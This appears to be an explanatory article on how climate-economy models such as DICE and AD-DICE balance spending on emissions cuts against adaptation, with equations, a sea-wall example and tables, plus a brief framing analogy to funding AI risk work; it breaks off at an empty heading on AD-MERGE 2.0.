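# The optimal mix of mitigation and adaptation in climate-economy models, and what it implies for AI risk spending

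## What are the models choosing between?

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) link the economy, greenhouse gas emissions, warming and climate damage. Economists use them to work out what a climate policy costs, what it saves, and which policy leaves people best off over a century or more. The classic versions compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. Some later versions add spending on protection, such as sea walls and heat-tolerant crops. They calculate how a planner should split money between cutting emissions and protecting people, and how much damage to accept. Funders of AI risk work face a similar choice between limiting dangerous AI capabilities and strengthening society's defences against them.

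The best-known IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which dates from around 1990. Its creator, the Yale economist William Nordhaus, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for bringing climate change into long-run economic analysis (Business Standard, *William Nordhaus, Nobel laureate who put a price on carbon, dies*). *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the equations of the latest version, DICE-2023.

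### The chain from output to welfare

The calculation starts with output. In each five-year period people and capital produce goods, and the model then takes off two climate-related losses:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A K^γ L^(1−γ)

Here A is productivity, K is capital, L is labour and γ is the weight of capital in production. Λ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share that climate damage destroys.

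Economic output produces emissions, and the planner chooses μ, the fraction of them to avoid. The cost of avoiding them, Λ = θ₁μ^θ₂, rises faster than μ because the cheapest cuts come first. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the cost of avoiding all emissions at 11% of world output in 2020, falling to 2.7% by 2100 as technology improves.

The carbon dioxide that people emit builds up in the atmosphere. Oceans and land absorb part of it, but that share shrinks as they take in more. A higher concentration traps more heat. In DICE-2023, each doubling of the concentration eventually warms the surface by 3 °C, with a delay while the oceans warm. Damage depends only on temperature and rises with the square of warming. The world loses 3.1% of output at 3 °C above the preindustrial level and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 points come from a synthesis of published studies and 1 point from work on climate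 tipping points. Barrage and Nordhaus add the remaining half point on their own judgement, for harms that the studies leave out. They concede that reliable long-run damage estimates are extremely hard to produce, and they also run the model with damage three times as high.

People either invest or consume what remains. Investment adds to the next period's capital. Consumption produces utility, the model's measure of well-being, and an extra dollar adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one. The model multiplies each period's utility per head by population and by a discount factor, which is smaller for later periods, then adds up all the periods. The program searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that maximizes this sum, called discounted welfare. The best path depends heavily on the discount rate. At a constant 4.5% a year, the near-term rate in DICE-2023, a $100 loss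 fifty years from now counts for about $11 today.

On these assumptions, the best path avoids 39% of emissions in 2050 and 84% in 2100. The world still warms by 2.6 °C by 2100, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies, and climate damage reduces that year's output by 2.3%. Deeper cuts would prevent more of that damage, but they would cost more than the harm they prevented.

According to Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, the 2016 edition of DICE has only two decisions per period, how much to consume and how far to cut emissions. Adaptation, such as building a sea wall, is not a separate choice in the model.

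### A town, a sea wall and an emissions cut

Mitigation is spending that reduces warming, mainly by cutting emissions. Adaptation is spending or adjustment that reduces the harm from a given amount of warming. A hypothetical coastal town illustrates how each is counted.

Suppose rising seas would cost a town $10 million a year in flooding if nobody did anything. These are the town's gross damages. The town can build a wall. Each extra metre costs more than the one before, because a higher wall needs a wider base, and each extra metre keeps out rarer floods.

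| Height of wall | Cost of wall ($m a year) | Residual damages ($m a year) | Net damages ($m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 metre | 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 metres | 1.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| 3 metres | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 metres | 3.6 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

Residual damages are the flood losses that remain despite the wall. Net damages are residual damages plus the cost of the wall. De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009) used these definitions in *AD-DICE* when they added adaptation to Nordhaus's model. They also defined a protection level, P, as the fraction of gross damages that adaptation avoids. The three-metre wall avoids $6 million of the $10 million in gross damages, so P is 0.6.

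A global emissions cut instead reduces gross damages, the losses the town would suffer if it built no defenses. The cut slows sea-level rise, so these damages fall to, say, $7 million. It also reduces flood losses in every other port, and heat and drought losses inland. The town could not achieve this alone, because its own emissions are far too small a share of the world's to affect sea level noticeably.

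The World Bank working paper *Balancing Expenditures on Mitigation of and Adaptation to Climate Change* (Lecocq and Shalizi, 2007) adds up what it calls the full climate bill, which consists of mitigation, adaptation before the harm arrives, adaptation after it arrives, and the damages that remain.

### The planner's problem

The planner wants the smallest discounted bill. In one line:

minimise Σₜ dₜ × [ M(μₜ) + A(Pₜ) + R(Tₜ, Pₜ) ]

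M is the cost of mitigation, A is now the cost of adaptation, and R is residual damages, which depend on warming T and protection P. The discount factor for period t is dₜ. The planner picks μ and P for every period, and warming in any period depends on all the emission cuts made before it. Models in the DICE family actually maximise discounted welfare, but *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020) describes the resulting path as one that in effect minimises damages and mitigation costs together. Modelling adaptation explicitly adds the middle term, A.

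Economists solve such a problem by comparing marginal cost, which is what the next unit of a measure costs, with marginal benefit, which is the harm that unit prevents. For the town, the third metre of wall costs an extra $1.0 million a year and prevents $1.1 million of flood damage, so it is worth building. The fourth costs $1.6 million and prevents $0.5 million, so the town should stop at three metres, even though a four-metre wall would prevent $6.5 million of losses for a total cost of $3.6 million.

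Emission cuts follow the same rule over a longer horizon. Each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided today prevents a little damage in each of many later years. Economists call the discounted sum of that damage the social cost of carbon. On the optimal path in DICE-2023, it is $59 for a tonne emitted in 2025, in 2019 prices, so a cut that year is worth making if it costs less than $59 a tonne. According to *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025), the marginal cost of cutting emissions in standard DICE equals the marginal damage per tonne in every period.

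At the optimum, the last dollar on walls and the last dollar on emission cuts each prevent one dollar of discounted harm. Otherwise, the planner could gain by moving money. For example, if the last dollar on walls prevents $1.50 of harm and the last dollar on emission cuts prevents 80 cents, shifting a dollar from cuts to walls prevents another 70 cents of harm. A government whose climate budget is too small to reach the optimum should still equalise the two returns, at some figure above a dollar.

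Spending slightly more or less than the optimum does little harm, because the last dollars spent near that point bring benefits worth about what they cost. Barrage and Nordhaus find that their best path raises the present value of world consumption by about $120 trillion over current policy, while a path that keeps warming below 2 °C raises it by $107 trillion. The difference is about 0.2% of the total present value of world consumption.

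### How the two measures differ

Mitigation works slowly. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) explains in its account of DICE that greenhouse gases accumulate over decades and temperature follows with a lag. In AD-DICE, de Bruin and colleagues find that few of the benefits of mitigation arrive in the first 60 years. Some adaptation, such as switching crops or turning on the air conditioning, helps almost at once. Other adaptation is slower. A sea wall takes years to build and then protects for decades, but even a wall starts protecting people long before an emissions cut has much effect on sea level.

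Mitigation also has a wider reach than adaptation. It lowers every climate risk everywhere, including risks that nobody has yet identified, as Lecocq and Shalizi point out. This makes it a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country helped pay for it. An adaptation measure such as a dyke mostly helps the people behind it.

This difference in reach makes adaptation harder to measure than mitigation. Analysts can count any emissions cut in tonnes, but no common unit covers a dyke, a drought-tolerant seed and a heat-wave alert. In the models, P therefore expresses all adaptation as avoided damage. In 2007, Lecocq and Shalizi accepted this solution in principle but judged it impractical, because economists knew too little about damages and about what particular measures achieve. Setting a single protection level for the whole world therefore involves a lot of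 guesswork.

Finally, mitigation and adaptation draw on the same income. De Bruin and colleagues include this competition in AD-DICE and find that it hardly matters there, because spending on each is small relative to total output. It may matter more in a poor country. Lecocq and Shalizi warn that developing countries could struggle to pay for adaptation after a disaster, especially if the disaster also shrinks their tax revenue.

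The wall and the emissions cut draw on the same budget and reduce the same damages, so doing more of one lowers the benefit of the other. If an emissions cut lowers the town's gross damages to $7 million and all the losses shrink in proportion, the third metre of wall prevents only about $0.8 million of flood damage. That is less than the metre costs, so the town should build only two metres. The planner therefore has to choose the wall and the emissions cut together.

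### How adaptation came into the models

Early models mostly did not represent adaptation explicitly. Füssel (2010), in *Modeling impacts and adaptation in global IAMs*, says this is because economists designed IAMs to inform mitigation policy. For that purpose, a modeller needs to estimate the harm from warming, but not how much people did to reduce it.

In *On the representation of impact in integrated assessment models of climate change* (1998), Tol and Fankhauser reviewed more than twenty models and called for, among other things, damage functions that respond to the degree of adaptation. De Bruin and colleagues later reported that most of these models omitted adaptation. Modellers who did include it usually did so in one of two ways. Some made it implicit by assuming a level of adaptation, often the best possible level or none, inside the damage function. Others modelled the cost and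 time of adjusting to a new climate, which de Bruin and colleagues call induced adaptation. Neither method lets a user change the amount of adaptation and see the effect.

Only one model in the survey, PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), included adaptation as a policy variable for every kind of damage. Hope, Anderson and Wenman gave it two settings in 1993: no adaptation or aggressive adaptation. The aggressive programme cost €0.5 trillion and prevented €17.5 trillion of damage, a return of 35 to 1. De Bruin and colleagues consider these figures unrealistic compared with the empirical literature. With only two settings, the model also cannot show how much adaptation is right. Later studies allowed finer choices, but each covered only one kind of harm. Tol and Dowlatabadi studied malaria in 2001 and found that overambitious mitigation could make the effects of climate change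 worse by leaving people less able to adapt. In Tol's 2007 model, the planner could choose any level of coastal protection against rising seas.

By then the case for making adaptation explicit across all damages was strong. An OECD working paper, *Integrated Assessment Modelling of Adaptation Costs and Benefits*, observes that most models that included damages implicitly assumed the optimal amount of adaptation, the amount that minimises adaptation costs plus residual damages. A government cannot use such a model to work out what happens if it builds too few flood walls, or to see how much of a damage figure comes from flooding and how much from the cost of the walls.

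Some economists objected that a planner should not decide how much to adapt, because households and firms do most of the adapting themselves. De Bruin and colleagues reply that many forms of adaptation are public, and that even private decisions are made by someone in the region. They also doubt that markets would reach the best level on their own, since people lack information about climate effects and some projects are too big for the market to provide. These arguments justify including adaptation in the model, but they don't show that any government could bring about the level that is optimal in the model.

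### What "optimal" means

The planner in these models has powers that no government has. In DICE, the planner has perfect foresight and knows exactly how the price of mitigation will change and how costly each level of warming will be. Cai stresses that the standard model also contains no random events, and reports that adding five interacting tipping risks to a version of DICE raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

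The planner also sets policy for the whole world. In the optimal path of DICE-2023, every country takes part from 2025 under harmonised carbon prices. Barrage and Nordhaus call such assumptions "highly optimistic" and offer the result as an efficiency benchmark for other policies. Outside the model, no single country controls global mitigation, and a mayor deciding on a sea wall has to take the world's emissions as given.

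## How does AD-DICE calculate the best split?

DICE gives one damage figure for each level of warming. Nordhaus assumed that people adapt as well as they can, so the figure combines what they spend on adapting with the losses they still suffer. De Bruin and colleagues built AD-DICE by separating these two amounts. In each ten-year period, the model's planner chooses both a protection level and an emissions cut.

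### Splitting the damage figure

The model starts with gross damages (GD), before any adaptation. With T for warming in °C above the 1900 level and Y for world output, they are:

GD/Y = 0.0012T + 0.0023T^2.32

Residual damages (RD) are what remains at protection level P:

RD = GD × (1 − P)

Adaptation costs (PC, for "protection costs") depend on how much protection people want:

PC/Y = 0.115P^3.60

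Protection costs rise faster than the level of protection because people take the cheapest and most effective measures first. Avoiding the first 15% of gross damages costs about 0.01% of output, avoiding 30% costs 0.15%, and avoiding all of them would cost 11.5%. Net damages are the sum of residual damages (RD) and protection costs (PC).

In this equation, the cost of a given protection level does not depend on temperature. Avoiding 30% of gross damages takes the same share of output at 1 °C of warming as at 4 °C, although gross damages are nearly 18 times as large at 4 °C. This assumption is optimistic about adaptation in a hot world, because a town would probably need a higher and more expensive wall to prevent the same share of its flood losses if the sea rose further.

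### Fitting the model to DICE99

De Bruin and colleagues chose the five parameters in these equations, three for gross damages and two for adaptation costs, to reproduce DICE99, a version of Nordhaus's model from around 2000. They took the warming path from DICE99's optimal policy and searched for the values that brought AD-DICE's net damages along that path closest to those in DICE99. Discounting gave errors in later periods less weight. They also required P to be at its best level in every period.

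Matching the total leaves the split largely open. The DICE99 damage curve has only two coefficients, so many combinations of five numbers can come close to it. De Bruin and colleagues therefore added limits from published estimates. They applied them at 2.3 °C, the warming that DICE99 reaches after 130 years, when the carbon dioxide concentration has doubled. At that point:

- P had to lie between 0.3 and 0.8.
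- Adaptation costs had to make up 7–25% of total damages.
- Adaptation costs had to come to 0.1–0.5% of GDP.

Both limits on costs come from Tol, Fankhauser and Smith's 1998 review of impact studies. The range for P draws on four other publications.

The return on adaptation spending varies widely within these limits. If P is 0.3 and "total damages" means net damages, each dollar spent on adaptation avoids about $5.70 of damage when adaptation costs are 7% of the total, and about $1.30 when they are 25%.

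To check the fit, de Bruin and colleagues ran a statistical test of whether the two damage series are equal. They report a p-value of 0.99 and interpret it as the chance that the series are equal, but a p-value does not measure that. The result means only that the test detected no difference, which is unsurprising because they chose the five numbers to make the difference as small as possible.

### A worked example

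The best protection level makes GD × (1 − P) + PC as small as possible. Raising P a little avoids damage at the rate GD/Y and adds cost at the rate 3.6 × 0.115 × P^2.6, or 0.414P^2.6. At the best level these two rates are equal, so:

P = (GD/Y ÷ 0.414)^(1/2.6)

At 2.3 °C, gross damages are 0.0012 × 2.3 + 0.0023 × 2.3^2.32 = 0.0186, or 1.86% of output. Dividing 0.0186 by 0.414 gives 0.045, and raising that to the power 1/2.6 gives a P of 0.30. Adaptation then costs 0.115 × 0.30^3.6, or 0.16% of output, and residual damages are 1.30% of output.

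The table repeats the calculation at other temperatures, using the published equations. De Bruin and colleagues do not report these figures themselves.

| Warming | Gross damages (% of output) | Best P | Adaptation costs (% of output) | Residual damages (% of output) | Net damages (% of output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2.3 °C | 1.86 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
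| 3 °C | 3.30 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 2.40 |
| 4 °C | 6.21 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 3.22 | 4.05 |

Even with the best possible adaptation, people still suffer more than half of gross damages at 4 °C.

The best P rises with warming because gross damages grow while the cost of a given P stays the same. If that cost grew in proportion to gross damages, the best P would be the same at every temperature.

At 2.3 °C, adaptation costs are about 11% of net damages, well within the limits, but P is 0.303 before rounding, almost exactly the lowest value that de Bruin and colleagues allowed. This suggests that the limit, more than anything in DICE99, determined how much protection adaptation provides in the model. With a lower limit, adaptation might have achieved less.

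### The return on adaptation is an assumption

In the worked example, adaptation at 2.3 °C avoids damage worth 0.57% of output and costs 0.16%. At 4 °C it avoids 3.0% and costs 0.83%. The ratio is 3.6 both times, and the algebra shows why. At the best protection level:

GD/Y = 3.6 × 0.115 × P^2.6

Multiplying both sides by P gives:

(GD × P)/Y = 3.6 × 0.115 × P^3.6 = 3.6 × PC/Y

The left side is the damage that adaptation avoids, and the right side is 3.6 times its cost. Adaptation in AD-DICE avoids $3.60 of damage per dollar spent at any temperature, because the exponent in the cost equation is 3.60. If the exponent were 2, adaptation would avoid $2 of damage per dollar.

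The ratio is an average over all adaptation spending. At the optimum, the last dollar spent avoids only one dollar of damage. People arguing for an adaptation budget are likely to quote the average, but AD-DICE provides no independent evidence for it. Although the ratio is far below the 35 to 1 in the PAGE model, it also comes from an assumption about costs.

### One decade at a time

In AD-DICE, people pay for adaptation and benefit from it within the same decade, and it gives no protection in later decades. De Bruin and colleagues give sunblock, air conditioning, and different crops and holiday destinations as examples, but acknowledge that sea walls and early warning systems do not work this way.

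This assumption removes most of the competition for money between adaptation and mitigation. Adaptation at its best level returns more than it costs within the decade, so it leaves people with more to spend on everything else, including emissions cuts. At 2.3 °C, it avoids damage worth 0.57% of output and costs 0.16%, a gain of about 0.4%.

A sea wall could do so, because the town pays for it years before it prevents most of the flooding. De Bruin and colleagues left this kind of adaptation to future work, and *Plan or React* (Agrawala, Bosello and colleagues, 2011) later included it.

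### How adaptation changes the value of emissions cuts

An emissions cut lowers gross damages, but adaptation would have avoided a fraction P of those damages anyway. Each dollar of gross damages that the cut prevents therefore saves people only 1 − P dollars. By the equations above, that is 70 cents at 2.3 °C and 52 cents at 4 °C.

People would also adjust their adaptation slightly in response to the cut, but this does not change the result if the cut is small. At the best protection level, spending a little less on adaptation saves as much money as it adds in damage.

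To calculate the social cost of carbon, the planner likewise multiplies the gross damage a tonne causes in each decade by that decade's 1 − P, then discounts the results and adds them up.

Emissions cuts still become more valuable as the world warms. Gross damages rise by 1.7% of output per extra degree at 2.3 °C, and by 3.4% at 4 °C. Multiplying by 1 − P reduces these rates to 1.2% and 1.8%, so the harm from further warming rises by about half instead of doubling.

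### What the model recommends

On the optimal path, P ranges from 0.09 to 0.45 and averages 0.33. De Bruin and colleagues summarise this as adaptation, "as calibrated", avoiding a third of gross damages. The equations give a best P of 0.09 at about 0.4 °C of warming and 0.45 at about 3.7 °C. Residual damages make up a large part of total climate costs throughout, while mitigation costs start low and climb steeply.

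De Bruin and colleagues then compared four policies: the best mix of both measures, adaptation alone, mitigation alone, and neither. The best mix gives the highest welfare, followed by adaptation alone and then mitigation alone. In a 2007 working-paper version, they put the gain in utility over doing nothing at 4.08% for both measures, 3.15% for adaptation alone and 2.21% for mitigation alone.

The relative sizes of the percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the zero point of the utility scale is arbitrary. Adaptation alone achieves 77% of the combined gain, and mitigation alone 54%. These shares sum to more than 100% because the two measures are partly substitutes, so each would prevent some of the same damage as the other.

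The ranking compares how much would be lost if one measure disappeared entirely, so it does not show where the next dollar should go and should not be read as advice to fund adaptation first. The "mitigation alone" case assumes that nobody switches crops or buys an air conditioner for two centuries, which no government is proposing. In the best mix, the last dollar spent on either measure brings the same benefit.

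Timing also affects the comparison, because mitigation works slowly. In their results section, de Bruin and colleagues report that adaptation has the larger net benefits until 2140, after which mitigation becomes much more beneficial. In their conclusion they give the date as 2100, and in the working paper's conclusion they also mention 2130. They do not explain the difference. The 2140 date may compare benefits after subtracting costs, while the 2100 date may compare only the damage prevented. Mitigation would overtake adaptation sooner in the second comparison, since it ignores the cost of cutting emissions.

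The planner cuts emissions less when adaptation is available. This saves money early on, so the net benefits of mitigation are higher until 2120 than they would be without adaptation. After that they are lower, because the smaller early cuts bring later generations fewer benefits. Mitigation has less effect on adaptation, at least at first. De Bruin and colleagues find that the best protection level in early decades hardly changes when the planner can also cut emissions, since the cuts have not yet affected the climate.

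They warn that a government looking only at the near future would probably spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation. People alive now pay for mitigation, but most of its benefits go to people born later.

### Changing the assumptions

De Bruin and colleagues ran the model with a utility discount rate that starts at 3% and declines over time, and then with rates 0.5 and 1.5 times as high. A higher rate leads to less mitigation and more adaptation. A planner who gives less weight to the future cuts emissions less, so the world warms more and people in later decades have more damage to adapt to. Discounting affects adaptation only indirectly, because the costs and benefits of adaptation fall in the same decade.

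These runs show how the amounts of each measure change, but not whether adaptation alone would still beat mitigation alone at a low discount rate. De Bruin and colleagues say that changing the discount rate will change the ranking of the four policies, because the policies distribute costs so differently over time. *Economic Aspects of Adaptation to Climate Change*, an OECD working paper that applies their method to both DICE and RICE, also finds that the comparison between the two measures depends crucially on the discount rate and the size of future damages, and that mitigation becomes more important as the present value of damages rises.

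A second set of runs varied climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The higher setting leads to more mitigation and, until 2190, more adaptation. After 2190 it leads to less adaptation, because by then the extra emissions cuts have reduced the damage. The lower setting reverses all of these effects.

However, the coefficient that de Bruin and colleagues changed determines how strongly the air responds to trapped heat in each period, and probably does not control eventual warming. They equate it with the heat capacity of the upper ocean. The runs therefore seem to vary how fast the world warms, and do not show what happens if it eventually warms much more or less than DICE99 assumes.

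The third test replaced the adaptation cost equation with one that becomes very steep once P passes 0.3:

PC/Y = 0.000082 × (1/(1 − P))^8.19

De Bruin and colleagues refitted gross damages to go with this cost curve, which gave GD/Y = 0.00058T + 0.0027T^2.20. The match to DICE99 was as close as before, with the same p-value of 0.99, and the four policies kept the same order. They conclude that their results are robust to the choice of cost curve.

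For the amount of adaptation, this is too optimistic. The next table compares the two versions, again by arithmetic from the published values.

| | 2.3 °C, original curve | 2.3 °C, steeper curve | 4 °C, original curve | 4 °C, steeper curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best P | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Adaptation costs (% of output) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Residual damages (% of output) | 1.30 | 1.27 | 3.22 | 3.64 |
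| Net damages (% of output) | 1.46 | 1.43 | 4.05 | 4.09 |
| Damage avoided per dollar of adaptation | $3.60 | $3.50 | $3.60 | $5.10 |

At 4 °C, the steeper curve roughly halves the adaptation budget but leaves net damages almost the same, so matching DICE99 gives no reason to prefer either budget. The return on adaptation is also no longer constant, which confirms that the fixed ratio of 3.6 came from the shape of the original equation.

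At 2.3 °C, the best P under the steeper curve is 0.302, so both versions give a value almost exactly at the lower limit of 0.3. This strengthens the suspicion that the limit determined the result and that it largely explains the average protection level of a third.

### Does leaving adaptation out bias advice on emissions?

AD-DICE recommends almost the same emissions cuts as DICE99, though slightly smaller ones in later periods. The cuts are similar because de Bruin and colleagues built AD-DICE with nearly the same net damages as DICE99 at each temperature. A planner deciding how far to cut emissions needs to know how much net damages would fall, but not how they divide between the cost of sea walls and the damage from floods.

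De Bruin and colleagues note that the match also holds with other discount rates and climate settings, without refitting. This adds less support than it seems to, because they had already matched the damage at a given temperature, and those settings change how warm the world gets and when, but not that damage.

They tentatively conclude from this match that the mitigation advice of older models shouldn't be rejected just because those models leave adaptation implicit. This reasoning is sound as long as people actually adapt as well as the damage figures assume.

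By the 1 − P rule, emissions cuts are worth more than in DICE99 if people adapt less than the best amount. If people at 2.3 °C achieve only half the best protection level, P is 0.15, and each dollar of gross damages that a cut prevents saves 85 cents instead of 70. The cut is then worth about 22% more than in DICE99. If people did not adapt at all, it would be worth 44% more at 2.3 °C and nearly twice as much at 4 °C. In either case, a government that took its emissions target from DICE99 would be cutting too little.

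*Economic Aspects of Adaptation to Climate Change* supports this reasoning. In its simulations, a good policy on either mitigation or adaptation matters more when the other falls short of its best level. De Bruin and colleagues also list imperfect adaptation as a subject for further research, but they do not present it as a limit on their conclusion about older models.

In the working paper, de Bruin and colleagues add another condition, defending the older models only "as long as mitigation and adaptation decisions are separable". AD-DICE makes them separable by assuming that neither measure directly affects the cost of the other. In reality, air conditioning can increase emissions, so more adaptation may call for more mitigation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, judged such links ambiguous and small in a 2007 assessment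 that the working paper cites.

Irreversible changes could be a bigger problem. De Bruin and colleagues point out that if the Greenland ice sheet began to collapse, adaptation might be the only option left. They add in the working paper that some irreversible changes might instead leave only mitigation. AD-DICE includes neither case, and its smooth cost curve has no point beyond which protection becomes impossible.

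## When should adaptation be built in advance, and when left until harm arrives?

In the first version of AD-DICE, people pay for adaptation and benefit from it in the same decade. Modellers call this flow adaptation, or reactive adaptation, because people can wait to respond until harm arrives. A clinic, for example, treats more malaria patients when the disease spreads. Stock adaptation, or proactive adaptation, is capital that people build beforehand. Sea walls, reservoirs and early warning systems cost money at the start, then protect people for many years while they slowly wear out.

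Most kinds of harm call for some adaptation built in advance and some left until the harm arrives. In farming, for example, Agrawala and colleagues note that an irrigation system makes later changes to crops and watering more effective. *AD-MERGE 2.0* (Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) treats stock adaptation, the kind built in advance, as a public good within each region of its model, because a sea wall protects everyone behind it.

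### Why the wall has to come first

In a new version of the coastal town example, the town expects no flooding in the 2030s and more flooding each decade after that. A wall costs $10 million, takes a decade to build and protects the town from the next decade on. A fifth of the wall wears out every decade, and the town spends $2 million each time to restore it.

Building the wall a decade sooner costs the town this $2 million plus ten years' interest on the $10 million. The interest comes to $1.0 million at a discount rate of 1% a year and $5.5 million at 4.5%, the near-term rate in DICE-2023.

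| Decade | Damage the wall would prevent ($m) | Cost of having it ready, at 1% ($m) | Cost of having it ready, at 4.5% ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040s | 4 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 2050s | 8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 2060s | 12 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

At 1%, the wall is worth having in the 2040s, so the town has to start building in the 2030s, before any flooding. If it waits for the first flood, the wall will not be ready until the 2050s. At 4.5%, the wall would cost more than it saved in the 2040s, so the town starts building a decade later and accepts $4 million of flood damage in the meantime.

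A higher discount rate reduces the value of building flood walls in advance but not the value of flow adaptation, such as pumping out floodwater, so it shifts spending from walls to pumps.

The town in this example knows exactly when the floods will come, as the planner in the models does. A real town that is unsure how fast the sea will rise might gain by waiting to learn more, but waiting could also lead to heavy losses if the floods come early.

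### How the models combine stocks and flows

The stock of adaptation follows the same rule as any other capital:

next period's stock = (1 − δ) × this period's stock + new investment

Here δ is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the stock that wears out each period. Agrawala and colleagues set it at 5% in AD-DICE and 10% in AD-WITCH, the second model in their study. If these rates are annual, as depreciation rates usually are, an unmaintained stock loses half its value in about 14 years in AD-DICE and 7 years in AD-WITCH. Many sea walls last much longer, so these rates probably understate the case for building sea walls early. Agrawala and colleagues report that their results held at other rates.

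The models then combine the stock with flow spending in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one kind of adaptation can replace the other. If σ were zero, the two would work only in fixed proportions, so extra walls would be useless without extra pumps. If σ were infinite, a planner could swap one for the other at a constant rate. The models use values in between, so a planner can replace walls with pumps, but each further wall takes more pumps to replace than the last.

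In AD-MERGE 2.0, the function is:

PT = β₁ × [β₂ × SAD^ρ + (1 − β₂) × FAD^ρ]^(β₃/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

SAD is the stock of adaptation, FAD is flow spending, and PT is the protection they provide together. The weight β₂ sets the importance of the stock, and β₁ scales PT. In every region β₃ is below 1, so each addition to both kinds of adaptation achieves less than the one before.

A simple case shows why a mix works best. Let σ be 2, give stock and flow equal weight, and set β₁ and β₃ to 1. One unit of stock and one of flow give a PT of 1. Two units of stock alone give only 0.5, and reaching 1 takes four. Agrawala and colleagues describe a similar penalty in AD-DICE, where people limited to one kind of adaptation must spend almost twice as much for the same protection.

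That penalty depends on σ, for which Agrawala and colleagues had no empirical estimates. They chose 2 for AD-DICE and 1.2 for AD-WITCH. The values of ρ in AD-MERGE 2.0 imply elasticities between 1.7 and 2.5, depending on the region.

Residual damages (RD) are gross damages (GD) divided by one plus total protection:

RD = GD/(1 + PT)

The share of damage avoided, which the previous section called the protection level P, equals PT/(1 + PT). A PT of 1 therefore halves the damage, and a PT of 3 leaves a quarter of it. P approaches 1 as PT rises but never reaches it, so no amount of spending can avoid all damage, unlike in the first AD-DICE.

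### How the mix changes over the century

Agrawala and colleagues added stocks to AD-DICE and compared it with AD-WITCH, which is based on the World Induced Technical Change Hybrid (WITCH) model. WITCH has a detailed energy sector and divides the world into 12 regions. Each region maximises its own welfare and takes the others' choices as given, whereas AD-DICE has a single planner for the whole world. Kelly de Bruin, who helped create AD-DICE, also added stocks and flows to its regional counterpart, AD-RICE, in a separate 2011 paper, but the published comparison does not include AD-RICE.

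AD-WITCH also includes adaptive capacity, meaning the knowledge and institutions that make stock and flow adaptation more effective. Generic capacity, which includes education, income and public health, grows with the economy's productivity and costs the adaptation budget nothing. Regions have to invest in specific capacity, which includes early warning systems and research on drought-resistant crops. Specific capacity depreciates at 3%, more slowly than physical defences such as walls.

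Generic and specific capacity have an elasticity of substitution of only 0.2, so neither can do much without the other. A warning system, for example, needs trained staff and working institutions. Another CES function, with an elasticity of 1.2, combines capacity with stock and flow adaptation. The data are sparse. Agrawala and colleagues set spending on specific capacity at 1% of world spending on education and research, or $164 billion in 2060, and admit that the share is arbitrary.

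They then ran both models without a mitigation policy. The table shows how each model divides adaptation spending. The flow shares are the remainder after subtracting the published figures for stock and capacity.

| Share of adaptation spending | AD-DICE, 2035 | AD-DICE, 2100 | AD-WITCH, 2035 | AD-WITCH, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | almost 80% | about 60% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Specific capacity | not included | not included | almost 45% | about 15% |
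| Flow | about 20% | about 40% | about 10% | about 40% |

In both models, the planner spends mostly on advance measures at first and moves towards flow adaptation as damage grows. Much of the apparent disagreement between the models about stocks comes from classification, since early warning systems and health infrastructure count as stock in AD-DICE but as capacity in AD-WITCH. Stock and capacity together make up about 80% of total spending in AD-DICE and 90% in AD-WITCH in 2035, and about 60% in both in 2100.

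The two models use almost the same data on adaptation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The mix of stock and flow also depends on judgements about each kind of damage. AD-DICE divides adaptation to each kind between the two, while AD-WITCH mostly assigns a whole category to whichever type dominates. Agrawala and colleagues treat farm adaptation in AD-WITCH, one of the largest categories, as flow in their main text but list it as stock in an appendix table.

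Adaptation starts immediately at a low level in AD-DICE but only around 2025 in AD-WITCH. The cost of adaptation rises with GDP in AD-DICE, whereas in AD-WITCH it stays fixed in dollars while the value of what it protects grows, as when a dyke of the same height protects a town that is getting richer. Early adaptation in AD-WITCH is therefore expensive relative to the value it protects. Regions in AD-WITCH also have more generic capacity later on, which makes their spending more effective. Agrawala and colleagues consider both cost assumptions defensible.

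By 2100, adaptation costs 0.8% of world GDP in AD-DICE and 0.6% in AD-WITCH. Over the century, discounted at 3%, its benefits are 1.8 times its costs in AD-DICE and 2 times in AD-WITCH. Both ratios are well below the 3.6 in the first version of AD-DICE. Agrawala and colleagues call them upper bounds, because the runs include no mitigation policy, which leaves more damage for adaptation to prevent.

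They also tested the effect of the discount rate. The standard runs reduce the weight of future well-being by 3% a year, a rate that declines over time. When they lowered this to 0.1%, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, the share of stock in AD-DICE rose by almost 20%, to 82% of adaptation spending. This matches the example of the town. They report that stock and capacity together rose by 10% in AD-WITCH, to almost 55%. But the two never make up less than about 60% in the table above, so the figure may refer to stock alone.

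A strong mitigation policy has the opposite effect on the mix. In Agrawala and colleagues' model, holding greenhouse gas concentrations at 550 parts per million reduced total adaptation spending, and spending on stock and capacity fell more than spending on flow. Emission cuts and sea walls both cost money now and prevent harm later, so emission cuts can replace sea walls more easily than they can replace air conditioning.

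### What AD-MERGE 2.0 adds

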